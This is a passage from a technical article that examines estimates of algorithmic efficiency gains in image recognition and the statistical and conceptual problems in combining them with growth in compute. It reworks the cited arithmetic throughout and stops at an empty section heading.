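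Hernandez and Brown reported that efficiency doubled every 16 months. Their paper gives the period as seven years in the abstract and six years in a table. The first and last records in OpenAI's list are dated 1 June 2012 and 28 May 2019, so seven is correct. A 44-fold gain is about 5.5 doublings, or one every 15.4 months over seven years. Over six years, it would be one every 13 months. A straight line fitted to all six records on a logarithmic scale gives 15.8 months, which rounds to the published figure. The doubling time varies less than the total gain, since even a 30-fold gain over seven years would mean a doubling every 17 months.

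### The ResNet-50 threshold

To see whether the rate depended on the threshold, Hernandez and Brown repeated the comparison at ResNet-50's accuracy of 92.9%. They reported that EfficientNet-b1, a slightly larger version of EfficientNet-b0, reached it with a tenth of ResNet-50's compute. They gave the period as four years and the doubling time as 17 months, close to the AlexNet result.

These numbers don't quite agree, because a 10-fold gain in four years is a doubling every 14 months, not 17. OpenAI's list also labels the gain from ResNet-50 to EfficientNet-b1 as 10-fold, although the compute it lists falls from 17 units to 0.75, a 23-fold gain. The 0.75 may omit the factor of three for training. EfficientNet-b1 does about 0.70 billion operations per image and needed 71 passes, which comes to 0.74 units without that factor and 2.2 with it. Including the factor would make the gain 7- or 8-fold,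 which roughly fits a 17-month doubling time.

If this explanation is right, the conclusion that the two rates are similar still holds, but the 10-fold figure is too high. Even so, two thresholds on one dataset are weak evidence. The research organisation Epoch AI, whose researchers later used a statistical model to estimate a nine-month doubling time, criticised the method because its results depend on the benchmark and threshold chosen.

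Efficiency seems to have improved faster in other fields. Hernandez and Brown estimated that the transformer needed 61 times less compute to match the English-to-French translation results that Seq2Seq had achieved three years earlier. They also found an 8-fold gain in about a year for programs that play Go. They had only one or two comparisons for each task, and the Go result reflects mainly the work of a single research group.

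### What the 44-fold gain doesn't include

None of the 44-fold gain comes from hardware, because a faster or cheaper chip doesn't change how many operations a network needs. Hernandez and Brown compared their result with Moore's law, which they said would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period. Some readers have mistakenly taken this to mean that better hardware accounts for a factor of 11, leaving only a factor of four for algorithms.

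The 11-fold figure is a separate reduction in the price of each operation. OpenAI's summary defines Moore's law as a doubling of operations per dollar every two years, which gives 2^3.5 ≈ 11 over seven years. This rate was assumed rather than measured from the prices of the chips involved. If it was right, and if EfficientNet-b0 used its chip as fully as AlexNet did, reaching AlexNet's accuracy would have cost about 480 times less in 2019 than in 2012. Hernandez and Brown also multiplied the 25-fold gain up to 2018 by the 300,000-fold growth in the largest training runs to get a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute, a step they called more speculative.

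Hernandez and Brown believed that AlexNet was itself a large advance in efficiency over older methods, but their measurement starts with AlexNet and they didn't try to quantify that gain. To do so, they would have had to estimate how much compute the older methods would have needed to match AlexNet, and no one had scaled those methods up that far.

They argued that such unmeasured gains are probably larger than the measured ones, perhaps 100-fold or more. One example was DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games. They guessed that scaling it up to play Go as well as AlphaGo, the first program to beat a top professional, could easily have taken over 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo used. They also pointed out that the gain becomes astronomically large if the comparison goes back far enough, because the alternative to a modern algorithm is then trying every possible answer.

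The argument is plausible, but the numbers are guesses. The comparison with trying every answer is also not very informative, because almost any working algorithm would show an enormous gain. Hernandez and Brown acknowledged that such huge numbers may not mean much, and recommended instead comparing how performance rises with compute under each method.

### Fewer operations don't always save time

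Critics object that the 44-fold figure measures operations, not running time, and that most of the gain comes from using sparser networks. The first objection is largely correct for the networks with published timings. Hernandez and Brown counted operations because arithmetic speed, rather than memory or communication, had usually been the limit in their own research. The networks that set the later records are exceptions to this pattern.

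MobileNet, ShuffleNet and EfficientNet all save arithmetic with depthwise convolution. Each filter in a convolutional layer produces a grid of numbers called a channel. In an ordinary layer, every filter reads all the channels from the layer before. In a depthwise layer, each filter reads only one channel, and a second layer of 1-by-1 filters combines the channels. With 256 channels and 3-by-3 filters, an ordinary layer needs 9 × 256 = 2,304 multiplications for each output number. The depthwise and 1-by-1 layers together need 9 + 256 = 265, almost nine times fewer.

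However, an ordinary convolutional layer, like the Linpack benchmark, uses each number many times after fetching it from memory, while a depthwise layer uses it only a few times. According to *On the Efficiency of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024), an ordinary layer does roughly C times as many operations per byte of memory traffic as a depthwise layer, where C is the number of channels. A depthwise layer can therefore leave most of a chip's arithmetic units idle.

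This remains a problem in newer designs. *Fast and Memory-Efficient Wavelet Convolutions via I/O-Aware Reformulation* (2026) analyses a layer based on depthwise convolution that does about 1.6 operations per byte. Below about 50 operations per byte, memory rather than arithmetic limits the chip's speed.

Tests on graphics chips show the same effect. *ShuffleNet V2* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) tested group convolution, a milder form of the same idea in which each filter reads one group of channels. It compared networks with one group and with eight, adjusting their width to keep the number of operations the same. On a GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, the narrowest networks processed 2,451 batches per second with one group and 634 with eight. The widest processed 437 and 230. On a phone processor, eight groups made the networks at most 30% slower, so operation counts are a better guide to speed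 on the small devices MobileNet and ShuffleNet were designed for than on graphics cards.

*Constructing Fast Network through Deconstruction of Convolution* (2018) reports that a 1-by-1 convolution ran faster than a 3-by-3 depthwise one despite needing far more operations. Software was partly responsible. *Speed/accuracy trade-offs for modern convolutional object detectors* (2016) reports that a GPU did fewer operations per millisecond with MobileNet than with a dense ResNet, and suggests that Nvidia's software was better optimised for dense convolutions. *Diagonalwise Refactorization* (2018) presents a way to speed up the training of depthwise layers by converting them into ordinary ones, although the conversion adds parameters.

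*Benchmark Analysis of Representative Deep Neural Network Architectures* (Bianco, Cadene and colleagues, 2018) timed over 40 networks on a Titan Xp, a top consumer graphics card. The next table estimates how much of the efficiency gain translates into saved time by multiplying the paper's time per image, measured in batches of 64, by the number of passes that Hernandez and Brown recorded.

| Network | Passes to the threshold | Milliseconds per image | Gain in operations | Estimated gain in running time |
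|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90 | 0.15 | 1 | 1 |
| MobileNet v1 | 11 | 0.53 | 11 | 2.3 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 24 | 0.56 | 21 | 1.0 |

MobileNet's 11-fold gain shrinks to about 2-fold, and ShuffleNet's 21-fold gain disappears. ShuffleNet needed less than a fifth of AlexNet's arithmetic per image but took almost four times as long, so the card was doing about a twentieth as many operations per second.

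The estimate is rough. Bianco and colleagues timed recognition, not training, so the calculation assumes that the backward pass slows every network by the same factor. Their ShuffleNet may also have been a slightly different version. Better software for depthwise layers would raise the estimates for both later networks.

EfficientNet-b0 should do better, because half of its gain on a logarithmic scale would already exceed 6-fold and fewer passes alone account for 22-fold. Bianco and colleagues tested only earlier networks, so its speed has to be estimated from theirs. It would reach the threshold about 9 times as fast as AlexNet if it used the card as poorly as MobileNet v1 did, but only about twice as fast if it used the card as poorly as ShuffleNet v1. Later designers recovered some of the lost speed. *Searching for Fast Model Families on Datacenter Accelerators* presents EfficientNet-X,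 a series optimised for running time instead of operation counts. On two kinds of data-centre chip, it was up to twice as fast as EfficientNet, or slightly more, with similar accuracy.

The other part of the objection, that the gain mostly reflects sparsity, has weaker support. EfficientNet-b0 needed half as much arithmetic per image as AlexNet, and the rest of its gain came from learning in fewer passes. Depthwise layers may also have helped it learn in fewer passes, because the arithmetic they save can be used for a deeper or wider network. But batch normalisation and better learning-rate schedules also speed up learning, and neither makes a network sparser.

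### Reasons the figure could be too low

Hernandez and Brown thought 44-fold was more likely to be an underestimate, even for progress after AlexNet. One reason was that only AlexNet had been tuned to reach AlexNet's accuracy. Designers usually tune a network for its final accuracy, so the later networks might have reached AlexNet's 79.1% sooner if they had been tuned for it. The 2.1-fold gain from shrinking ResNet-50 supports this. Hernandez and Brown also believed their copy of AlexNet had better starting weights than the original, which would make the 2012 baseline look more efficient than it was.

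Their other reasons concern speed. Newer chips can do arithmetic with less precise numbers, which is faster, and newer software makes fuller use of a GPU. Both save time, but neither appears in a count of operations or makes that count too low. The timings above also suggest that the record-holding designs made poorer use of a GPU than AlexNet did.

Some of the errors therefore raise the estimate and others lower it, and no one has rerun the whole comparison with every network tuned for the threshold. OpenAI invited other researchers to submit more efficient networks to its public list, but last updated the list on 1 June 2020, less than two months after creating it.

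### What a measure in dollars mixes together

Measuring cost instead of operations avoids the problem of idle chips but has other problems. DAWNBench, a contest run by the Stanford DAWN research project, ranked entries by the price of the cloud computing needed to reach 93% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. Hernandez and Brown noted that the cost had fallen 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60, in less than a year. They dated the cheaper run to September 2017, but it is listed on the leaderboard under September 2018, 11 months after the first entries.

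The two runs used different networks and different hardware. The expensive one trained a 152-layer ResNet for 13 days on four Nvidia M60 GPUs. The cheaper one trained a 50-layer ResNet, which needs about a third of the arithmetic per image, for under three hours on one of Google's TPUs. The size of the fall in cost also depends on the starting point. Stanford DAWN submitted another 152-layer run in the same month that cost $1,113, and the fall from that run is 88-fold.

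Google's own entries allow a partial breakdown, because four of them used ResNet-50 on what the leaderboard lists as the same type of machine.

| Date | Training time | Cost | Price per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | 12 h 27 min | $82.07 | $6.60 |
| April 2018 | 8 h 53 min | $58.53 | $6.59 |
| September 2018 | 5 h 53 min | $27.00 | $4.60 |
| September 2018 | 2 h 45 min | $12.60 | $4.60 |

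The cost fell 6.5-fold in six months because training time fell 4.5-fold and the hourly price fell 1.4-fold. The shorter time presumably reflects better software and training methods, but the leaderboard doesn't separate their effects. Stanford DAWN's *An Analysis of DAWNBench v1, a Time-to-Accuracy Benchmark for Deep Learning* (2018) examined the best entry in a similar contest on CIFAR-10 by removing its optimisations, and found that it needed software, hardware and training improvements together to perform well.

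Prices can also differ for the same run. The DAWNBench leaderboard lists an April 2018 entry from the research group fast.ai at $72.40, but *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25* (2018) gives the group's actual cost as $25. Chips and algorithms don't explain this almost threefold difference. DAWNBench's cost fell 184-fold in 11 months, while algorithmic efficiency would have improved only about 1.6-fold in that time at Hernandez and Brown's 16-month doubling time.

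## What do statistical models fitted to many networks say?

A formula fitted to the results of many published networks can be used to estimate how accuracy depends on training compute, training data and the year. By this method, better algorithms and more compute each account for about 45% of the accuracy gained on ImageNet since AlexNet, and more data for about 10%. The same formula implies that algorithmic efficiency doubled every nine months, almost twice as fast as Hernandez and Brown found by comparing 16 networks at one level of accuracy. Both of the formula's estimates are very uncertain, because compute grew and algorithms improved over the same years, so their effects are hard to separate.

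### A first attempt with 51 networks

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, collected ImageNet results for 166 networks. They could work out the computing for only 62 of them, because few papers report it, and they fitted their formula to 51. With a term for the calendar year, it was:

log₁₀(error) = constant − 0.11 × log₁₀(compute) − 0.04 × year

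Ten times as much compute reduces the error by 22%, and the error falls by 9% a year at the same compute. About three years of better algorithms therefore reduce the error as much as a tenfold increase in compute, which is equivalent to doubling compute about every 11 months.

However, "compute" here means the operations in a single pass through the network, not the total used in training. Training a network for longer or on more images doesn't change this figure, so the year term includes any benefit from longer training. Thompson and colleagues were also unsure what the trend meant, and suggested that it might apply less to cutting-edge networks and that better algorithms might themselves need more compute to work.

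### Accuracy as the product of two terms

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), two researchers at Epoch AI, then built on this dataset in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*. They estimated the total training compute of 124 networks, either by counting operations, as in the LeNet-5 calculation, or from the training time and type of chip, often assuming 30% utilisation. They took at most three of the best networks from each paper. They left out networks designed by architecture search and re-implementations of older networks, whose reported results they considered unreliable.

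Their formula is:

logit(P) = logit(σ(C) × σ(D)) + ε

C = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × ln(compute)

D = β₁ + β_year × (year − 2012) + β_data × ln(data)

P is the network's top-1 accuracy. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the logit is its inverse. C is the effective compute budget and D is the effective data budget, both on a logarithmic scale. ε is random error. Compute and data are measured as multiples of AlexNet's 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and 1.28 million images, so both logarithms are zero for AlexNet.

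Because the formula multiplies the two terms, a shortage of either compute or data limits accuracy. AlexNet's compute term is 0.71 and its data term is 0.86. With the methods and images of 2012, extra compute could not raise the predicted accuracy above 86%.

| Coefficient | What it measures | Estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| α₁ | AlexNet's starting level in the compute term | 0.889 | 0.584 to 1.920 |
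| α_year | Yearly gain in the use of compute | 0.159 | 0.028 to 0.212 |
| α_compute | Gain from more compute | 0.154 | 0.075 to 0.229 |
| β₁ | AlexNet's starting level in the data term | 1.783 | 1.194 to 2.315 |
| β_year | Yearly gain in the use of data | 0.019 | −0.036 to 0.089 |
| β_data | Gain from more images | 0.063 | 0.038 to 0.089 |

The paper labels these 95% intervals in one place and 90% in another. The interval for β_year includes zero, so there is no clear evidence that later algorithms made better use of each image. The interval for α_year doesn't include zero, but its upper end is more than seven times its lower end.

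### Dividing the gain between the factors

In this formula, the accuracy a factor adds depends on what else has already changed, as it did in Karpathy's experiment with digits. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore used Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over all six orders in which algorithms, compute and data could change. The Shapley values always add up to the total gain.

A simpler example has two factors and only two orders. Start with AlexNet, then add three years of better algorithms and ten times the compute. The formula's prediction for AlexNet itself is:

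σ(0.889) × σ(1.783) = 0.709 × 0.856 = 60.7%

Three years of algorithmic progress add 3 × 0.159 = 0.477 to C and 3 × 0.019 = 0.057 to D. Ten times the compute adds 0.154 × ln(10) = 0.355 to C.

| Order | Accuracy after the first change | Accuracy after both | Gain from algorithms | Gain from compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms first | 68.8% | 73.2% | 8.1 points | 4.4 points |
| Compute first | 66.4% | 73.2% | 6.7 points | 5.8 points |
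| Average | | | 7.4 points | 5.1 points |

Algorithms therefore account for 59% of the 12.5-point gain and compute for 41%. The order in which the two are counted matters less than it did for Karpathy's digits, since the share for algorithms is 65% if they are counted first and 54% if they are counted second.

The uncertainty in the coefficients matters more. If nothing else changes, the share for algorithms falls to about 25% with α_year at the bottom of its interval and rises to about 66% with α_year at the top. This range isn't a proper confidence interval, because a different α_year would normally come with a different α_compute. But Erdil and Besiroglu gave no intervals for their published shares, and the range suggests that they would be wide.

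### The published shares

The table below gives some of the paper's results. ResNeXt-101 is a later relative of ResNet, BiT-L is a very large ResNet trained on many more photographs, and ViT-H/14 is a vision transformer.

| Comparison | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 64.9% | 35.1% | None |
| AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | 70.6% | 29.3% | None |
| AlexNet to BiT-L | 40.8% | 47.2% | 12.1% |
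| AlexNet to ViT-H/14 | 43.7% | 44.4% | 11.9% |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-H/14 | 35.2% | 43.4% | 21.4% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 24.9% | 49.8% | 25.4% |

Epoch AI summarised the results as roughly 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data. This split fits the step from AlexNet to ViT-H/14 well, but not the other comparisons. Data has no share in the first two rows because those networks trained on the same number of images as AlexNet.

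Algorithms have a smaller share in the later comparisons because later networks used much more compute and data. The formula assumes that algorithms improve at the same rate every year, so it couldn't detect a slowdown in algorithmic progress. Erdil and Besiroglu assumed a constant rate because they had too few early networks to estimate a separate rate for each year, and they warned readers not to conclude that the pace had been constant.

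Most of the algorithmic gain works like extra compute. Of the 64.9% of the gain attributed to algorithms from AlexNet to ResNet-50, 59.7 points come through the compute term and 5.2 through the data term. Measuring the gain in log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), instead of percentage points hardly changes the shares.

The paper's figures for the total gain seem to contain a mistake. It gives 23.7 points for AlexNet to ResNet-50, but it also gives 24.8 for AlexNet to ViT-H/14 and 10.9 for ResNet-50 to ViT-H/14, which would make the AlexNet to ResNet-50 gain only 13.9. The smaller number also fits the coefficients better, since three years of algorithmic progress and ten times the compute produced 12.5 points in the example above. The percentage shares may still be correct.

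None of these shares isolates the contribution of hardware. The paper's conclusion describes algorithms and hardware as contributing roughly equally, but the formula contains compute, not chip speed, and much of the growth in compute after 2012 came from using more chips and spending more money. The shares also cover only the years after AlexNet, so they can't explain how AlexNet improved on LeNet or won the 2012 contest.

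### From coefficients to a nine-month doubling time

The formula also gives a rate of algorithmic progress. One year adds 0.159 to C, and compute would have to grow by a factor of e^(0.159/0.154), or about 2.8, to add the same amount. (The paper describes this as an expansion of about 101% a year, which sounds like a doubling. It is a continuous growth rate, and growth at that rate multiplies effective compute by about 2.7 in a year.) The doubling time is:

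12 × ln(2) × 0.154 / 0.159 ≈ 8.1 months

The published doubling time is 8.95 months, with a 95% interval of 3.55 to 25.40. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated it by bootstrapping. They repeatedly drew a new sample from their dataset, refitted the formula and averaged the resulting doubling times. They reported using 100 samples for the coefficients. If they used the same number here, each end of the interval depends on only two or three samples.

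The interval is wider than it looks, because small differences in doubling time compound. Hernandez and Brown measured a 44-fold gain over seven years. A doubling every 8.95 months would give a gain of about 670-fold over the same period. The gain would be 10-fold at the slow end of the interval and over 10 million-fold at the fast end.

The doubling time and the percentage shares measure different things. In the example above, three years of better algorithms are worth about a 22-fold increase in compute, while actual compute grew tenfold, so algorithms account for 59% of the accuracy gain and compute for 41%. Over half as many years, with a 3.2-fold increase in compute, the shares would be nearly the same, but the algorithms would be worth less than a fivefold increase in compute. We therefore can't tell how much algorithms reduced the compute needed just from knowing that they contributed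 45% of the accuracy gain. Calculating a share from a doubling time also requires knowing how much compute and data grew over the same period.

### Separating compute from time

Suppose every network had used exactly ten times as much compute as the networks of three years before. Compute and the year would then always rise together, so researchers could estimate only their combined effect, which is about 0.277 a year with the published coefficients. A formula that attributed all of this effect to algorithms would fit as well as one that attributed it all to compute, so the share for algorithms could be anything from zero to 100%.

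In answering readers' questions about the paper, the researchers agreed that compute rises with time but said that papers from the same year differ enough in compute to separate the two main effects. That defence is reasonable, but the differences aren't random. A team with unusually good methods might attract a bigger budget, or it might need less compute to get a publishable result. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, showed for language models that such choices can bias the estimated rate in either direction.

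Random errors in the compute estimates also tend to make compute's effect look smaller than it is. The publication year has almost no such errors, so some of compute's effect would appear in the year term and make algorithmic progress look faster.

The formula also treats compute and algorithms as substitutes, so enough of one can make up for a lack of the other. The researchers said they had assumed this rather than inferring it from the data. They thought compute and algorithms must complement each other to some extent, but that the effect would be noticeable only when one was far ahead of the other.

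Performance can be modelled as an average of a compute score and an algorithm score. The ordinary average is suitable if the two are substitutes, while the harmonic mean is better if both are essential, because it stays low when either score is low. For scores of 1.1 and 0.9, the ordinary average is 1.00 and the harmonic mean is 0.99, so no realistic dataset could distinguish them. For scores of 100 and 1, they are 50.5 and 2.0. Researchers normally train networks with the amount of compute typical for the year, so almost all of the available data resembles the first example, where the two averages nearly agree.

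More varied training runs could settle the question. For example, researchers could train one network with 2022 methods and one unit of compute, a second with 2021 methods and k units, and a third with 2020 methods and k² units. According to the formula, all three should score about the same if k is 2.8, and for other values of k the second network should score roughly between the other two. If the second network clearly beat both of the others for some value of k, compute and algorithms would be complements.

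Researchers have done something similar for linear programming, a method of finding the best plan under a set of constraints. As Erdil and Besiroglu describe, a team ran old programs on new computers and new programs on old computers, and found that the computers had become about 20 times faster and the algorithms about nine times better. (For a harder version of the problem that requires whole-number answers, the algorithms had improved about 50-fold.)

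Such an experiment would be harder to interpret for neural networks. The researchers pointed out that techniques for large networks often do worse than older ones when scaled down, and that few people try to make new methods work well with little compute. A new method might therefore do badly at small scale only because nobody had adapted it, which would make compute look more important than it is.

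### What else the year term includes

The year term covers everything that raised accuracy over time apart from compute and the number of images. That includes better network designs and training methods, but also anything that helped only on ImageNet. Network designers worked on the same 1,000 categories for a decade and could adjust their networks to suit them. The researchers who fitted the model acknowledged that some of this adjustment might not help with other photographs but would still count as algorithmic progress in their formula. They considered ImageNet a poor benchmark and used it because no better one had results for enough older networks.

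The choice of networks may also affect the year term. Journals and conferences expect more of a new network each year, so later networks with poor results for their compute are less likely to appear in the data. This would make progress look faster than it was for a typical network.

The estimates for data are weaker still. More than half of the networks were trained on exactly the same images, so there is little variation from which to estimate the effect of adding more. The others were usually trained first on a larger collection and then on ImageNet. The formula counts images from both collections equally, although those from the larger one may be less useful. The researchers tried to adjust for this, but it didn't improve the fit much.

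When Erdil and Besiroglu fitted the formula without further assumptions, about 5% of the bootstrap samples gave unrealistic values for the data coefficients. They therefore added a prior for each coefficient, a starting assumption that pulls it towards zero unless the evidence is strong. They chose the strength of the priors by testing how well the formula predicted networks left out of the fit. They reported that the priors were enough to stabilise the estimates, but the 10% share for data therefore depends partly on those priors.

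The formula also assumes that unlimited compute and data would produce perfect accuracy, which can't be quite right if, as the researchers estimated, 1% to 2% of ImageNet's images are mislabeled. They thought this mattered little for measuring past progress, since the best networks were only just above 90% accurate, but they didn't trust the formula to predict results far outside the range of their data.

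### Why the result differs from 16 months

The simplest explanation is chance, because Hernandez and Brown's 16 months falls well within the interval of 4 to 25 months. If α_year were 0.08, which is within its interval, instead of 0.159, the doubling time would be 16 months.

Erdil and Besiroglu suggested two other reasons, but neither is very convincing. The first is that AlexNet's accuracy is a low threshold, and low thresholds make algorithmic progress look slow. But their own formula gives a halving time of 7.7 months at 60% accuracy, which is close to AlexNet's level. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* also reports a similar rate at the higher ResNet-50 threshold, which also counts against this explanation.

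Their second reason is that they captured improvements in software, such as Nvidia's libraries for running convolutions quickly, which help re-implementations of old networks as much as new ones. But faster software doesn't change a count of operations, so it could affect their figures only for networks whose compute they estimated from training time. If later software made fuller use of the chips while they still assumed 30% utilisation, they would have underestimated the compute of later networks and overestimated their efficiency. The extra efficiency would then be an estimation error rather than progress that Hernandez and Brown had missed.

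The two methods also measure different networks at different stages of training. Hernandez and Brown used the most efficient network available at each date and stopped training the later ones as soon as they matched AlexNet. The statistical model is fitted to the final accuracy of fully trained networks, most of which were not the most efficient of their time. It excludes networks from architecture search, which should rule out EfficientNet-b0, the network behind the 44-fold gain. That exclusion would tend to slow the measured rate, which makes the nine-month figure harder to explain.

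No one appears to have repeated the analysis for vision with newer networks. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper co-written by both researchers, applied the same general approach to text. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) still cites the 2022 estimate among those of algorithmic efficiency, and notes that such estimates differ by a factor of about ten.

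## When is it legitimate to multiply the factors?

Multiplying growth in compute by a gain in algorithmic efficiency gives a meaningful total only if the gain holds at the scale of the larger system. The best-known example is a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute between 2012 and 2018. Its efficiency figure comes from small networks at AlexNet's level of accuracy. Experiments with language models suggest that some gains are much larger at large scale, so a total based on small-scale measurements can be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

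Multiplying factors is legitimate when the result is their product by definition. Training compute is the product of hardware speed, utilisation, number of chips and training time, and the cost of a run is the number of operations times the price per operation. Effective compute isn't guaranteed by definition in this way, because it refers to a hypothetical training run in which an old method matches a new system.

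### The 7.5-million-fold estimate

Hernandez and Brown multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in the compute used by the largest training runs, which OpenAI reported in 2018, by the 25-fold efficiency gain of ShuffleNet v2 over AlexNet. They didn't use EfficientNet's 44-fold gain because that model appeared only in 2019. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 80% of the product and efficiency for 20%.

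In "Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks", Hernandez and Brown defined effective compute by asking how much compute it would have taken to scale up 2012 methods until they matched 2018 systems. Scaling up meant more compute, a larger network, enough extra data to avoid overfitting, and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". They had first considered asking what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a huge budget, but no one can observe that. The nearest experiment would be to hire clever physicists and mathematicians who knew nothing of modern methods, and they considered that too expensive.

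The estimate covers only systems close to the largest of 2018, such as AlphaZero, which plays Go and chess. The largest training run used about 300,000 times AlexNet's compute, so that factor applies by definition, but the 25-fold efficiency gain does not. It was measured on small image-recognition networks, where ShuffleNet v2 matched AlexNet with a 25th of its compute. Multiplying the two factors is therefore valid only if the same gain holds for Go programs trained with millions of times as much compute as ShuffleNet v2.

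Hernandez and Brown called the estimate "somewhat defensible". They thought 25-fold was probably too low for the largest systems, because efficiency had improved faster in translation and their method misses the gains that first make a capability possible. They also acknowledged that some progress is specific to one field, and that image recognition might not be typical. These doubts are about the size of the factor and don't address whether a single factor can describe both small and large systems.

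### The condition in symbols

A network's error often falls as a power of its training compute, C, over a wide range. Suppose an old and a new method follow these curves:

old method: error = A · C^(−a)

new method: error = B · C^(−b)

Solving each equation for C gives the compute needed to reach a chosen error E. The efficiency gain is the ratio of the two:

gain = (A/E)^(1/a) ÷ (B/E)^(1/b)

If the exponents a and b are equal, E cancels and the gain is (A/B)^(1/a) at every threshold. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the two curves are parallel lines a constant horizontal distance apart. With exponents of 0.10, for example, a method whose error is 20% lower at any given compute needs about one-ninth of the compute to reach the same error.

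If the exponents differ, the gain depends on E. The table uses exponents of 0.10 for the old method and 0.12 for the new one, and sets A and B to 1.

| Error to reach | Compute, old method | Compute, new method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,024 | 323 | 3.2 |
| 0.25 | 1.05 million | 104,000 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 10 billion | 215 million | 46 |

A small difference in exponents turns a 3-fold gain into a 46-fold one. Someone who tested the two methods at an error of 0.5 would consider the new one a modest improvement.

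Multiplication still works in this case if the gain comes from the right scale:

growth in effective compute = growth in compute × gain at the larger system's scale

In the example, the gain grows as the new method's compute to the power of 0.2. A training run 300,000 times as large would therefore have about 12 times the gain, and using the small-scale gain would make the product about 12 times too low. If the new method had the smaller exponent instead, its advantage would shrink with scale and the product would be too high.

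### Easy and hard thresholds

Erdil and Besiroglu used their statistical model of ImageNet results to show how much the accuracy threshold can matter. For various top-1 thresholds, they calculated how quickly the compute needed to reach them had halved.

| Top-1 accuracy | Halving time in months |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 |
| 70% | 7.46 |
| 80% | 6.71 |
| 84% | 5.35 |
| 88% | 0.67 |

The times differ by a factor of more than 11, but nearly all of that comes from the last row. Without that row, they differ by a factor of only 1.4.

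The last row is also the least reliable. With only AlexNet's number of images, their formula limits accuracy to about 86% in 2012, and the limit doesn't reach 88% until 2023. About 28 times as many images would have raised it to 88% in 2012. Under the formula, no amount of compute can push accuracy above the limit, and just below it, a slight improvement in the use of data greatly reduces the compute required. The 0.67-month figure reflects this feature of the formula and isn't a measured rate of progress.

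Real networks can show the same problem, though. VGG-11, a network from 2014, needed more compute than AlexNet to reach any accuracy that AlexNet could reach, so by Hernandez and Brown's measure it was less efficient. But its final accuracy was higher. AlexNet could not have reached that accuracy with any amount of compute unless it were made larger, so VGG-11's gain at that level has no upper limit.

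Hernandez and Brown trained later networks to the level of an old one. Estimating effective compute requires the reverse experiment, training old networks to the level of the latest ones. Erdil and Besiroglu pointed out that this might be too expensive or even impossible. Hernandez and Brown suggested instead training the old method at several affordable sizes, fitting a curve to the results and extrapolating.

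### Algorithms that need the new hardware

Some methods are better at any scale, while others pay off only on big computers. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, proposed a way to separate the two. He divided progress in chess programs into better software, bigger computers and software that is better adapted to bigger computers. He then suggested two matches between an old program and a new one:

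- The old program runs on the hardware of its own time, and the tester finds out how little compute the new program needs to beat it. This measures how much better the new software is at the old scale.
- The new program runs on modern hardware, and the tester finds out how much compute the old program needs to compete. This measures the same improvement plus the adaptation to bigger computers.

Christiano imagined that the new program might win with 1% of the old hardware, while the old program might need 10,000 times the new hardware. The software gain would be 100-fold by the first test and 10,000-fold by the second. The 44-fold and 25-fold gains over AlexNet come from the first kind of test, but effective compute requires the second.

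*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) reports that Stockfish 8, which it describes as the strongest program of 2020, had a rating of about 3,400 under tournament conditions and still reached about 3,000 with the computing power of a 1997 desktop computer. It would have matched the world champion Garry Kasparov on a processor available in 1994, three years before IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat him. Much of the improvement in chess software would therefore have helped on old machines too.

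Neural networks may depend more on new hardware. In the discussion below Christiano's proposal, a participant who had run such tests reported that Leela, a chess program based on a neural network, gained slightly more from extra compute than traditional programs but played worse than they did when compute was limited. Christiano also wanted to exclude any knowledge that a new program had gained by using more compute than the old team could have used. EfficientNet-b0 raises a similar problem, because the 44-fold figure leaves out the compute its designers used to search for the architecture.

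Hardware also influences which algorithms researchers pursue. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argued that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better. Her main example is the long delay between the invention of deep convolutional networks and their wide acceptance, which she blamed largely on processors that executed one instruction at a time. She described a 2012 project that used 16,000 processor cores to learn to recognise cats, and another a year later that did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

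Hooker's claim that ordinary processors were badly suited to multiplying matrices is too strong. The type of processor used for LeNet-5 did well on Linpack, which consists largely of such arithmetic, and its main disadvantage was its low peak speed. But her broader argument holds for AlexNet, which would have taken at least a century to train on that processor. AlexNet's design would have been of no practical use in 1998, so there was no efficiency gain at that scale to multiply by the later gain in hardware.

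Hooker compared successful inventions to Tolstoy's happy families because both need many things to go right at once. If AlexNet would have lost the contest without GPUs, and also without ImageNet's labelled images, then each can be credited with the whole victory. Those shares add up to more than 100%, and independent factors can't represent them.

### Gains that don't accumulate

If a farm's apple harvest grows tenfold one year, its orange harvest tenfold the next and its pear harvest tenfold the year after, the total harvest hasn't grown 1,000-fold. Efficiency gains likewise may not multiply if they apply to different tasks or to networks that people no longer use. Cheaper arithmetic helps nearly every program, and the next generation of chips builds on it, but the gain from a training method carries forward only if later networks still benefit from it.

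The 7.5-million-fold estimate is open to this objection because it applies a gain in recognising photographs to systems that play games. Hernandez and Brown's best defence is that the ideas they credited for the gain, such as residual connections and normalisation, are not specific to images, so at least part of the gain could carry over. But ShuffleNet v2 was designed for phones, and much of its saving came from sparse layers that a Go program might not use.

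Some gains may also disappear with scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites a paper on filtering low-quality text out of a language model's training data. According to that paper, filtering helps when compute is limited, but with enough compute it is better not to filter at all. A forecaster who measured the benefit in a small model and multiplied it by the growth in compute would count a gain that the large model didn't get.

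### Counting the same gain twice

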